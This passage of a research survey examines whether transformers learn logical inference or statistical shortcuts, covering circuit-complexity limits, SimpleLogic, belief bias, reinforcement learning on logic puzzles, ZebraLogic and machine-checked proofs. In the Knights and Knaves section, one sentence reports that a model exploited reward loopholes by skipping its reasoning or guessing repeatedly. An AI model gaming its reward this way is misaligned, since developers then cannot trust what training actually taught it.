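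The researchers also trained Gemma 7B on people's answers, to compare it fairly with a symbolic program whose settings came from the same kind of data. Gemma then predicted people's answers to new lists of objects better than the symbolic program did. It predicted them about equally well for 20 rules left out of this training, because these combined the same logical parts as the others. The extra training made almost no difference on two new rules about whether an object had the minority or majority colour.

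These results are good evidence that a network can learn to use "and", "or" and "not" from text, without lessons designed to teach them. The evidence is weaker for quantifiers, but the models date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may do better. The training text also contains a great deal of explicit logic, so the results can't show how much of that logic a network would need.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

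Other research examines what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, leaving training aside. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this work, most of which compares transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of gates for AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

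TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve if their depth stays the same however long the input gets, and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that everything a transformer can compute in a single pass lies in TC0, assuming that the number of digits in its internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer does additions and multiplications at all positions at the same time, which these circuits can do at a fixed depth.

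Inference with definite clauses seems to need more than this. It belongs to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It is also P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be turned into a definite-clause problem by a simple translation. The reason is that definite clauses can describe any circuit. Take two propositions for each wire, "this wire is on" and "this wire is off". An AND gate then becomes three clauses:

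1. If the first input is on and the second input is on, then the output is on.
2. If the first input is off, then the output is off.
3. If the second input is off, then the output is off.

A NOT gate needs two clauses, and an OR gate needs three like those for AND. Forward chaining on these clauses computes the circuit's output, however deep the circuit is. Finding the output of an arbitrary circuit is a standard P-complete problem, so definite-clause inference is P-complete as well.

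Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, but most specialists believe it is. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every definite-clause problem in one pass, however it is trained. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, so we can't use it to predict the length at which a given model will fail. It also gives no reason to prefer symbolic programs to networks, because a forward-chaining program that had to stop after a fixed number of rounds would miss long derivations too.

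### How a chain of thought lifts the limit

A model that writes a chain of thought runs a new pass for every word, so no single pass has to make more than one deduction. The network's depth therefore doesn't limit the length of the derivation.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a chain of thought adds depends on its number of steps. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, transformers gain little beyond TC0. If it grows in proportion to the length, they can recognize every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with fixed memory can check. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, they can solve exactly the problems in P (also summarized in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, 2026). Those problems include definite-clause inference, so some transformer with a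 long enough chain of thought can do it for problems of any size.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that allowing more steps keeps making more problems solvable. Let r(n) be the number of steps allowed for an input of length n, where r(n) is at least n. For any ε above 0, some problems can be solved with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with r(n). A rougher version follows from earlier work on Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. That work showed that a Turing machine can imitate t steps of chain of thought in at most about t³ steps, and that chain of thought can imitate t steps of a Turing machine in about t steps. If t steps of chain of thought could do everything that t⁹ steps of chain of thought can, then a Turing machine with about t³ steps could do everything that one with t⁹ steps can, which the time hierarchy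 theorem rules out.

Le and colleagues sharpen this result by adding meaningless symbols to the input. The number of steps stays about the same but falls relative to the input's length, so they can widen a small gap between two budgets until the classic theorem applies. As a result, no fixed budget of this kind is enough for every problem a transformer could solve with more steps.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

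All these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that they studied expressive power "rather than analyzing learnability". Marcus's digit-copying network is a small example of the gap between what a network can represent and what it learns from training.

Many functions can fit the same training examples. Some follow the steps of a derivation, while others rely on features that happen to go with the right answer and may be easier to find. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* cites earlier findings that networks tend to learn such simple approximations instead of carrying out a procedure step by step. An example from logic is BERT, an early transformer language model. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, researchers constructed weights by hand that let BERT solve definite-clause puzzles, but training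 on examples of those puzzles did not find them.

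## Whether training on examples yields inference or statistical patterns

Training never found the hand-set weights for BERT, yet the trained BERT answered almost every test puzzle correctly. When the test puzzles come from the same source as the training puzzles, a score near 100% is not enough to tell whether the network uses forward chaining or a shortcut such as the length of the puzzle. Researchers therefore check whether accuracy drops under distribution shift, which means sampling the test problems in a different way from the training problems. The rules of logic stay the same, so the accuracy of a network that follows them should not drop.

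### Rules written in English

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) made an influential early claim that transformers can reason over written rules. Their program generated small theories of up to 16 facts and 9 rules and put them into simple English. One theory includes "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and the question is whether Bob is green. The program also derived the answers, counting whatever it couldn't derive as false. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to answer "true" or "false" directly, and called the trained models RuleTakers.

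RuleTaker answered more than 99% of questions correctly on theories it had never seen. A version trained on questions that needed at most three rounds of inference still scored 97.6% on questions that needed five, as one would expect if it had learned a general procedure. But a version trained on at most two rounds scored only 37.2% on the five-round questions. Another version, trained only on questions it could answer by looking up a stated fact, scored 100% on questions of that kind but 11.2% on the five-round ones, far below chance, because it had learned to label false anything the text didn't state outright.

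Clark and colleagues also deleted sentences from the theories. If every proof of a statement uses a certain sentence, deleting it should change the answer from "true" to "false". The model's answer changed 81% of the time. In the other cases, it still called the statement true, although the statement no longer followed. In another test, the researchers replaced each word with a random one, using the same replacement throughout, and trained RoBERTa again. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. This is limited evidence against a learned inference procedure, because the drop may partly reflect the added task of learning which word meant "if".

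The paper left open whether the model was "actually reasoning" and claimed only that the model's answers reliably matched those of a formal reasoner. Even this claim slightly overstates the results. On the most complex of four handwritten sets of rules about electrical circuits, the model trained on the deepest questions scored 76.7%. Nearly all its errors were on a type of question that had been very rare in training.

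### SimpleLogic

Honghua Zhang and colleagues gave the claim a harder test in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using SimpleLogic, a set of definite-clause puzzles with all the variety of English removed. Each puzzle has 5 to 30 propositions, such as "Alice is happy", whose adjectives come from a list of 150 and don't affect the answer. It has at most four times as many rules as propositions, and each rule has one to three conditions. The task is to determine whether a given proposition follows. A puzzle's depth, the number of rounds of inference it needs, is at most six.

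The hand-set BERT solves every puzzle that needs at most ten rounds of forward chaining, so the limit on what a transformer of fixed depth can compute is no obstacle here. Its first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and the proposition in question. Each later layer uses the same weights to carry out one round of forward chaining, and the last one also passes on the answer.

For training, the researchers needed a large sample of puzzles. Choosing uniformly from all possible puzzles would not do, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 propositions and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

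- **Rule-priority** draws the facts and rules at random and then works out what follows from them.
- **Label-priority** first decides at random which propositions are to be true, and then draws facts and rules that fit.

Either method can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic. The researchers drew 560,000 puzzles with each method, with equal numbers at every depth, and trained a BERT model on each sample. They also trained a BERT model on a mixture of the two and tested it on a slightly altered version of label-priority, in which a proposition tends to have more alternative proofs.

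| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 66.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
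| Both | Altered label-priority | 97.2% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

At depth 6, the model trained on rule-priority puzzles scored 95.5% on new puzzles of that kind but 57.3% on label-priority ones, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained on both kinds had a similar gap, scoring 95.6% on the mixture and 55.2% on puzzles from the altered sampling.

The errors of the model trained on label-priority puzzles can't be explained by a correct procedure that fails more often as derivations get longer. As the fourth row of the table shows, this model got a third of the rule-priority puzzles wrong at depth 1, where one round of inference is enough, and did better at depth 6 than at depth 2. The explanation is more plausible for the model trained on rule-priority puzzles, which scored 99.3% on the unfamiliar sampling at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3. A model that only guessed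 from the puzzles' surface features could hardly do that. Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT "has not learned to reason". This is right if reasoning means following the correct procedure throughout, but it seems too strong for the short derivations in the second row.

### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

Entailment in classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises can produce new conclusions but never removes existing ones. In the alarm example, the facts and rules entail that the guard wakes, and they still entail it no matter how many rules are added. So if two puzzles have the same facts and one has many more rules, the proposition in question is more likely to follow in that one. This holds for almost any way of sampling puzzles, unless the sampling is designed to prevent it.

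In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "true" for 50% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues call the number of rules a statistical feature because it correlates with the answer. The number of facts and the average length of the rules are also statistical features. Length matters because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

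To test whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers built a version of the rule-priority sample in which half the answers were "true" for any number of rules up to 80. The original model's score at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this version, so it had been relying on the count. A new model trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on label-priority puzzles at that depth, up from 57.3%, but most of the gap remained.

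Removing many features at once by this method takes a lot of computation. If a share p of the puzzles in a group have the answer "true", producing a balanced group of the same size requires generating 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles and discarding most of them. Of the puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true", which makes the factor about 5. Among those whose average rule length also fell in a narrow range, the share was 97.5% and the factor 20. Among those that also had exactly 58 rules, the share was 99.1% and the factor about 56. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody could remove all such features, since some may be too complicated for a person to describe.

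### Whether the result still holds

BERT is small by current standards and answers in a single pass. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Enrico Vompa and Tanel Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on the same two samplings. When asked for only the answer, the models did no better than chance on label-priority puzzles from depth 2 onwards. When they could write out their steps, one of them, Qwen 3, scored above 90% on both samplings. So BERT's small size doesn't explain its failure, but having to answer immediately may explain much of it.

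Vompa and Tammet then asked what it would take for a network to give the right answer without writing anything. They trained small transformers from scratch on rule-priority puzzles up to depth 6 and tested them on label-priority ones. A plain network with eight layers scored 56.8%. They made three changes:

- **Paired puzzles.** They took a puzzle, changed a few facts or rules so that the answer flipped, and added or removed others to keep the counts about the same. This cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.
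- **Full view of the problem.** In most language models, each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions. Here every position in the puzzle could draw on every other.
- **Derivations as a second task.** The network also learned to write out the steps that a forward-chaining program takes on each puzzle. It could not consult these steps when it gave its direct answer.

With all three changes, the network scored 85.7% on label-priority puzzles with eight layers, 99.3% with 24 and 100.0% with 128. The largest network scored 93.2% on puzzles deeper than any in training. It scored 78.0% when those puzzles could also have up to twice as many propositions.

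This answers part of the pessimistic argument. Making a counterpart for each puzzle takes much less work than generating 56 times as many puzzles as needed, and nobody has to list the features beforehand. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that the pairs don't remove every complicated feature. The experiment also shows that a network can learn to handle puzzles sampled differently from those in its training.

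Right answers alone were not enough, however. Without the derivations, networks with 16 or 32 layers did no better than one with eight. Without them, the paired puzzles also lowered accuracy on the training distribution by an average of 27.5 points. Vompa and Tammet's explanation is that the network had depended on the shortcuts and had nothing it could learn from once they were gone. A logic program produced the derivations, so this experiment belongs with those in which the rules enter through a program that labels the answers. Unlike BERT, the network also received a tag marking each word as a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

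Vompa and Tammet trained a network that applies a single layer eight times, which makes it similar to the hand-set BERT, whose reasoning layers all share the same weights. It scored 95.9% on label-priority puzzles, compared with 89.1% for a network with eight separate layers. Reusing a layer favours solutions that do the same thing in every round, but it does not build in a rule of logic.

### Symbols the network has never seen

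*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the symbols rather than the sampling. It trained ten-layer transformers on puzzles much like the rule-priority ones and had them write out each step of the forward chaining. The models did well on new puzzles with familiar symbols. When even one symbol was new, the standard transformer failed, usually because it left the symbol out of its derivation or wrote a familiar one in its place. Marcus's network made a similar error when it wrote 0 for a last digit that had never been 1 in its training examples.

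Part of the cause lies in the output layer, which has a vector of weights for each symbol. Lazić and colleagues proved that in one step of ordinary training, the distance between the vectors of two symbols that never occur as answers obeys

new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and r is an upper bound on the size of the activity that feeds into the output layer. The highest probability the model gives to either symbol on the training data is p. As the model learns that these symbols are never right, p approaches zero. The factor in brackets is then less than 1, and the two vectors move closer together until the model can barely tell one new symbol from another and can't use a rule such as "if U1 then U2".

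The researchers prevented this either by freezing the vectors at their random starting values or by resetting them every 100 steps so that they had no time to converge. With either method, the models learned to handle symbols they had never seen, as long as the training puzzles used enough different symbols. Adding a mechanism that copies symbols from the input to the output raised accuracy or reduced the variety needed. Used alone, this mechanism failed when every symbol was new.

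This result shows Marcus was right that ordinary training can leave a network unable to apply a rule to a new item, even when the network writes out its steps. But a standard transformer overcame the problem without built-in variables. Wholly new vocabulary items are rare for language models, but Lazić and colleagues found traces of the effect in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 unused vocabulary items. The smallest of these models needed about 5,000 fine-tuning steps to reach 90% accuracy on logic puzzles when the symbols were unused items, and fewer than 500 when they were letters or adjectives.

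In the position paper *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), including three of the same researchers, blame unsound deduction on the aim of training itself, which is to do well on average over some distribution of problems. They want researchers to aim for "exact learning", which requires the right answer on every possible input. The SimpleLogic results support their view, since a model could score 95.5% on average with the wrong procedure. However, exact learning is a severe standard that people don't meet either, as Lake and Baroni's participants showed.

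### Believable conclusions

The adjectives in SimpleLogic mean nothing, so what a model knows about the world can neither help nor mislead it there. In ordinary language it can do both. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Psychologists have studied it in people since at least the 1980s, mostly with syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises about "all", "some" or "no" members of a class. The tests cross validity with believability:

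| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All dogs are animals. All animals breathe. So all dogs breathe. | All dogs are animals. All animals have gills. So all dogs have gills. |
| Invalid | All dogs are animals. Some animals have tails. So some dogs have tails. | All dogs are animals. Some animals have wings. So some dogs have wings. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so a reasoner who attends only to form judges both the same way. Someone with belief bias tends to accept the argument about tails and reject the one about gills.

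Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models and people the same problems in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). The tasks were simple inferences from one sentence to another, syllogisms, and the Wason selection task. In the Wason task, the participant sees four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and has to pick the cards that could disprove the rule. People find this much easier when the rule is a familiar social one, such as a rule about who may drink alcohol. The researchers varied whether the content agreed with or contradicted common knowledge, and some syllogisms used nonsense words.

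On the simple inferences, people and models were both accurate, and the content made little difference. On syllogisms, both did clearly better when the content supported the correct answer. With nonsense words, both leaned slightly towards calling an argument valid but still responded to its structure. The effect of content therefore doesn't show that either the models or the people lacked a grasp of logical form.

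Later studies found the effect more widely. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites studies in which models chose the plausible conclusion of a syllogism whether or not it followed, and others that found the same effect with several rules of propositional logic. A likely reason is that most people who write down an argument believe its conclusion, so in text believability correlates with apparently good arguments, much as the number of rules correlates with the answer "true". To judge validity, a network trained on text would have to learn to ignore believability.

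A competition in 2026 measured the effect on 960 syllogisms, divided evenly among the four cells of the table above, as *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes. The organisers computed a "content effect" from the differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones. The final score, given in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), was

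accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

so a system kept its full accuracy only if its content effect was zero. One entry, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), gave small language models each argument in logical notation as well as in English. They reached up to 90% accuracy, and the notation could reduce the bias. This fits the idea that meaningful words cause the trouble, but results for small models with such help say little about how strong the bias is in the largest ones.

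A related weakness is confirmation bias, which here means keeping an earlier conclusion when new information counts against it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests for this with rules that allow exceptions. For example, birds normally fly, so a model may conclude that a particular bird flies, but it should withdraw that conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. *DERELAB* also reports that extended thinking before the answer suppresses the bias, with Qwen3-32B as its example.

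## What written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning add

BERT had to answer the SimpleLogic puzzles in a single pass. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and most of them learned to do so through reinforcement learning. Both changes affect what a network has to learn, and therefore whether it learns a procedure or a shortcut.

### A different learning problem

A network that must answer immediately learns only from whether its "yes" or "no" was right, which is how BERT came to rely on the number of rules in a puzzle. A model that writes out its steps can work one rule at a time, finding a rule whose conditions are already in the text and writing down its conclusion. Each step is much the same whether the derivation has two steps or twenty, so practice on short puzzles also helps with long ones.

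Networks can learn the steps from a teacher, as when Lazić and colleagues trained theirs to imitate derivations that a program wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns only from its own attempts. This works only if some of them succeed, so developers start from a language model that already has some skill from training on text. A shortcut that gives right answers still earns the reward, so the design of the puzzles matters as much as before.

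### One training step on a logic puzzle

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then Oliver is a knave, so both halves of his statement are false, which makes the "if and only if" true. But a knave can't say anything true, so Zoey must be a knave. Her statement is then false, which makes Oliver a knight, and his statement is true, as a knight's must be. The solver has to find the one set of labels consistent with everything said.

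*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a method called DAPO for the experiments described below. With DAPO's scoring, a training step on this puzzle could go as follows.

1. **Sample.** The model writes eight attempts. They differ because it picks each word at random, according to its own probabilities.
2. **Check.** A program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with the stored solution. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Suppose two of the eight are right.
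3. **Compare.** Each attempt gets the score (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.
4. **Shift.** Training adjusts the weights to make every word of the right attempts more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the scores. A limit removes the incentive to go on once a word is 28% more likely, or 20% less likely, than when the model wrote it.

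A correct attempt counts more when few attempts succeed. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores +2.65, but if seven are right, each of those seven scores +0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

The program judges only the final answer, so every word in an attempt gets the same score. Training therefore makes valid steps less likely if they appear in a failed attempt, and makes mistakes more likely if they appear in an attempt that reaches the right answer anyway. The method relies on valid steps appearing more often in successful attempts than in failed ones over a very large number of puzzles.

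### Training on Knights and Knaves

Xie and colleagues used a related method, with slightly different rewards, to train a language model with seven billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each involving three to seven people. Early versions of the reward had loopholes. For instance, the model skipped its reasoning or guessed repeatedly until the researchers tightened the rules about format.

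| People in the puzzle | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% |
| 8 (none in training) | 1% | 67% |

Eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 combinations, so guessing can't explain a score of 67%. The model's answers also grew from an average of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 2,000, and the model began to check its earlier steps, though no training example had shown it how. Its scores on two American mathematics competitions rose by 125% and 38% relative to its starting scores.

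The drop from 99% to 67% is still large for puzzles that all obey the same two rules. Puzzles with more people take more steps, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake, but the model could also have learned a procedure that works only within a certain range of puzzle sizes. To separate these explanations, researchers need to vary the length of the derivation and the kind of logic independently.

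### How ScaleLogic builds a problem

Wang and colleagues built ScaleLogic to do this. Each problem gives facts and rules in simple English, then four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows logically. The program that generates the problems works backwards from the conclusions.

The alarm puzzle can illustrate the method. The program starts with a conclusion, "the guard wakes", and creates the rule that the guard wakes if the siren sounds. To support the siren sounding, it adds the rule that an alarm and an open window together set off the siren. It stops at the chosen depth, here two, and lists the remaining conditions as facts: the alarm is on, and the window is open. The result is a proof tree with the conclusion at the root. The real problems concern people with nonsense properties, as in "Alice is abcde", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Each new condition uses a new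 property, so there is only one way to derive each conclusion.

The program builds four such trees and corrupts one axiom (a given fact or rule) in each of three of them. If it deletes "the window is open", the rule about the siren no longer applies, and "the guard wakes" no longer follows. In versions that include "not", it can instead reverse part of an axiom, such as by stating that the window is not open. The program then adds up to five distracting rules and shuffles everything.

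Each wrong candidate has a proof tree like that of the right one, but with a single break, so counting rules should help much less than it did in SimpleLogic. The researchers also checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with Z3, a widely used logic solver, which confirmed all the labels.

Five levels of logic build on one another:

| Level | Example of what it adds | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
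|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If Alice is a cat, she is a mammal | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Conjunction | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, she is a mammal | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Negation | If Alice is a mammal, she is not a bird | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Disjunction | If Alice is a pet, she is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Quantification | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

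A rule that yields "cat or dog" does not prove "cat". The program therefore adds either an axiom that rules out "dog", as in the butler argument, or a rule that leads from "dog" to the same conclusion as "cat".

### What deeper proofs cost

The last two columns of the table come from a series of training runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion adjustable values. For each level and depth, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy and counted the steps until it answered 90% of new problems correctly. The number of training steps T grew with the proof depth D according to

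T ∝ D^γ

so doubling the depth multiplies the number of steps by 2^γ. With implications only, that is 2^1.05, or about 2.1. The measured figures agree, with 27 steps at depth 32 and 53 at depth 64. With all five kinds of logic, the factor is 2^2.60, or about 6.1. There the model needed 98 steps at depth 8 and 414 at depth 14.

These factors understate the computation required, because deeper problems also have longer texts and longer answers. When the researchers counted arithmetic operations instead of training steps, the exponents at the two ends were 1.44 and 3.12, so doubling the depth multiplies the number of operations by 2.7 and 8.7, respectively. Starting with shallow problems and moving on to deeper ones lowered the top exponent from 2.60 to 2.30.

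Whether the resources required grow exponentially or as a power law matters more for the dispute than the exact exponents. With exponential growth, each extra step of depth would multiply the resources by a fixed factor, and deep proofs would soon be out of reach. A power law grows much more slowly, and it fitted the data better at every level of logic. However, the richest logic was tested only up to depth 14, so the power law may not hold for deeper proofs.

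The richer levels appear to be harder because of their logic, not just because their sentences are longer and more complicated. When the researchers padded the simplest problems with phrases that don't change their meaning, such as "and True" and "or False", the exponent barely changed.

### Whether the skill transfers

The trained models also improved on eight existing tests of mathematics and science. Their average score rose from 49.39% to 60.05% after training on the richest logic at depth 14. Training on implications alone never raised the average above 52%.

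The comparisons with other kinds of training are more informative than the gain itself. Wang and colleagues ran them with the richest logic at depth 8, giving each method about the same number of training examples:

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average on the eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for right answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
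| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

Imitation gave the best score on the logic problems but halved the score on everything else, because the model had learned to write these particular proofs and lost some of its other abilities. Practice with a random reward achieved nothing, so the model needed to find out which of its answers were right.

The choice of puzzles matters too. Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle and raised its average mathematics score from 44.51% to 48.17%. Training only on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, lowered the score slightly to 43.95%.

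The ScaleLogic reward ignores the reasoning steps, so a model could still reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore used a theorem prover to check 1,768 correct attempts by the model trained at depth 8. Of the statements the model made along the way, 94.6% followed from the premises. In 89.4% of the attempts, the final answer followed from statements the model had already made. This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers also produced mostly valid reasoning, though a forward-chaining program's steps are always valid and the model's were not.

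Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long chains of reasoning are not fundamental to the architecture and that better training could overcome them. Their results partly support this, because training the same design at greater depths kept extending the range of problems it could solve. But every trained model had a limit. Those trained at depths 12 and 14 did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth, even when allowed much longer answers. A forward-chaining program has no such limit, so it would be too strong to say that these models learned a rule they could apply at any depth.

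### Collapse on larger puzzles

The best-known evidence of such limits on puzzles of this kind comes from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 1,000 zebra puzzles has a row of houses and a list of attributes, such as the owner's name, drink and hobby. Clues such as "the person who likes milk is Eric" determine a single solution. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids before the clues rule any out, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes but about 10^17 for six and six. To solve a puzzle, a model had to get every cell of the grid right.

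| Model | Under 1,000 grids | Up to 1 million | Up to 10 billion | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

The clearest result in the table is that the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, outperform the other two. Lin and colleagues stress the decline from left to right, which they call the "curse of complexity". An early version of o1 wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning for each contradiction Z3 had to back out of on the same puzzle, but its reasoning stopped getting longer on the hardest puzzles.

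The difficulty of zebra puzzles is a weak excuse for the models' decline. The puzzles are NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in solving time in the worst case, and some decline is likely for any reasoner. But the solver Z3 had to backtrack only a few dozen times on puzzles that most of the models failed to solve.

These scores are now out of date. *MultiZebraLogic* reports that a later model, o3-mini, solved 88% of the puzzles in the third column. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) uses a new collection, ZebraExtreme, in which every puzzle is larger than any in the original set.

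*MultiZebraLogic* (2025) also found a weakness that has little to do with size. Adding red herrings, which are clues that don't help with the solution, lowered accuracy by about 15 points on puzzles with four houses and five attributes. Irrelevant clues can't change what follows from the others, so a reasoner that attended only to entailment would be just as accurate with them.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

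Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple made a more famous claim of collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved crossing a river, rearranging blocks and swapping checkers. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Close to that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method made little difference.

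Critics replied that the tests were partly at fault. Some river puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small for the number of people, but the scoring still counted the models as failing them. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move. A puzzle with n disks needs 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, more than the models had room to write. When critics asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one.

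The objection about the river puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about length explains fewer of the failures, because some models already failed at around ten disks, where the full list of 1,023 moves would have fit.

Occasional wrong moves may explain much of the rest. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* that if each move has an independent chance ε of being wrong, the chance of a perfect solution of length L is (1 − ε)^L. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. A tiny, constant error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse, so a collapse doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. A user who needs thousands of correct steps in a row would still want something to check them.

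Mannem and colleagues also ran new experiments on the same four puzzles. They trained two small, older language models on shortest solutions to predict the next position, then tested them on larger puzzles. The better model solved 81% of the larger block puzzles, but only the one-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes a single move. Neither model solved any river crossing. The researchers conclude that reliable reasoning over many steps requires built-in search or an explicit check of the constraints. The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, because the models imitated single moves without writing any reasoning or receiving any reward, and they had at most 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles to learn from.

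### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics is a harder test than puzzles, and it can be checked more strictly. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies every step. One invalid step makes the whole proof fail, even if the final answer is correct.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. It had trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, using Lean to check its attempts. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores for models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which people graded.

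A proof that Lean accepts is valid however the model found it, so the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. People translated the 2024 problems into formal statements by hand. A prose proof needs no translation, but it is unverified until someone checks it, and readers can miss a gap. Prose proofs written without Lean's help are in one way better evidence of learned logic, because the model has to avoid or notice its own mistakes instead of using Lean to discard invalid attempts.

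### Who applies the rules of logic

None of the networks trained on these puzzles contains a handwritten rule of inference, but the programs around them use logic. The ScaleLogic generator determines which conclusion follows, and the Knights and Knaves generator guarantees a single consistent solution. Some rewards involve logic more directly. Wong and colleagues also reward correct intermediate steps, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to supervise such steps.

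People who think that rules must be built in can argue that they still are, but in the reward rather than the architecture. The experiment with random rewards supports this argument, because the same model learned nothing from the same problems when the rewards had no connection to logic. They can also argue that a system that contained the rule would not fail on problems about three times as deep as those it trained on, as the trained models still do.

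People who think inference can be learned reply that a verdict gives the model very little information. In the longest ScaleLogic run, the model received about 850,000 verdicts, each only a 1 or a 0, with no rule and no indication of which step was wrong. The model had to find a way of reasoning that earned 1s. It then reasoned without outside help, whereas Sun and Meel's SAT-RL still calls a solver when it answers.

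A language model, rather than a person, can write the checking program. In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 418 small programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Training on these puzzles raised another model's score on a standard set of reasoning tasks from 65.9% to 75.2%. The rules in those programs came from a network that had learned from text, although ordinary code applied them.

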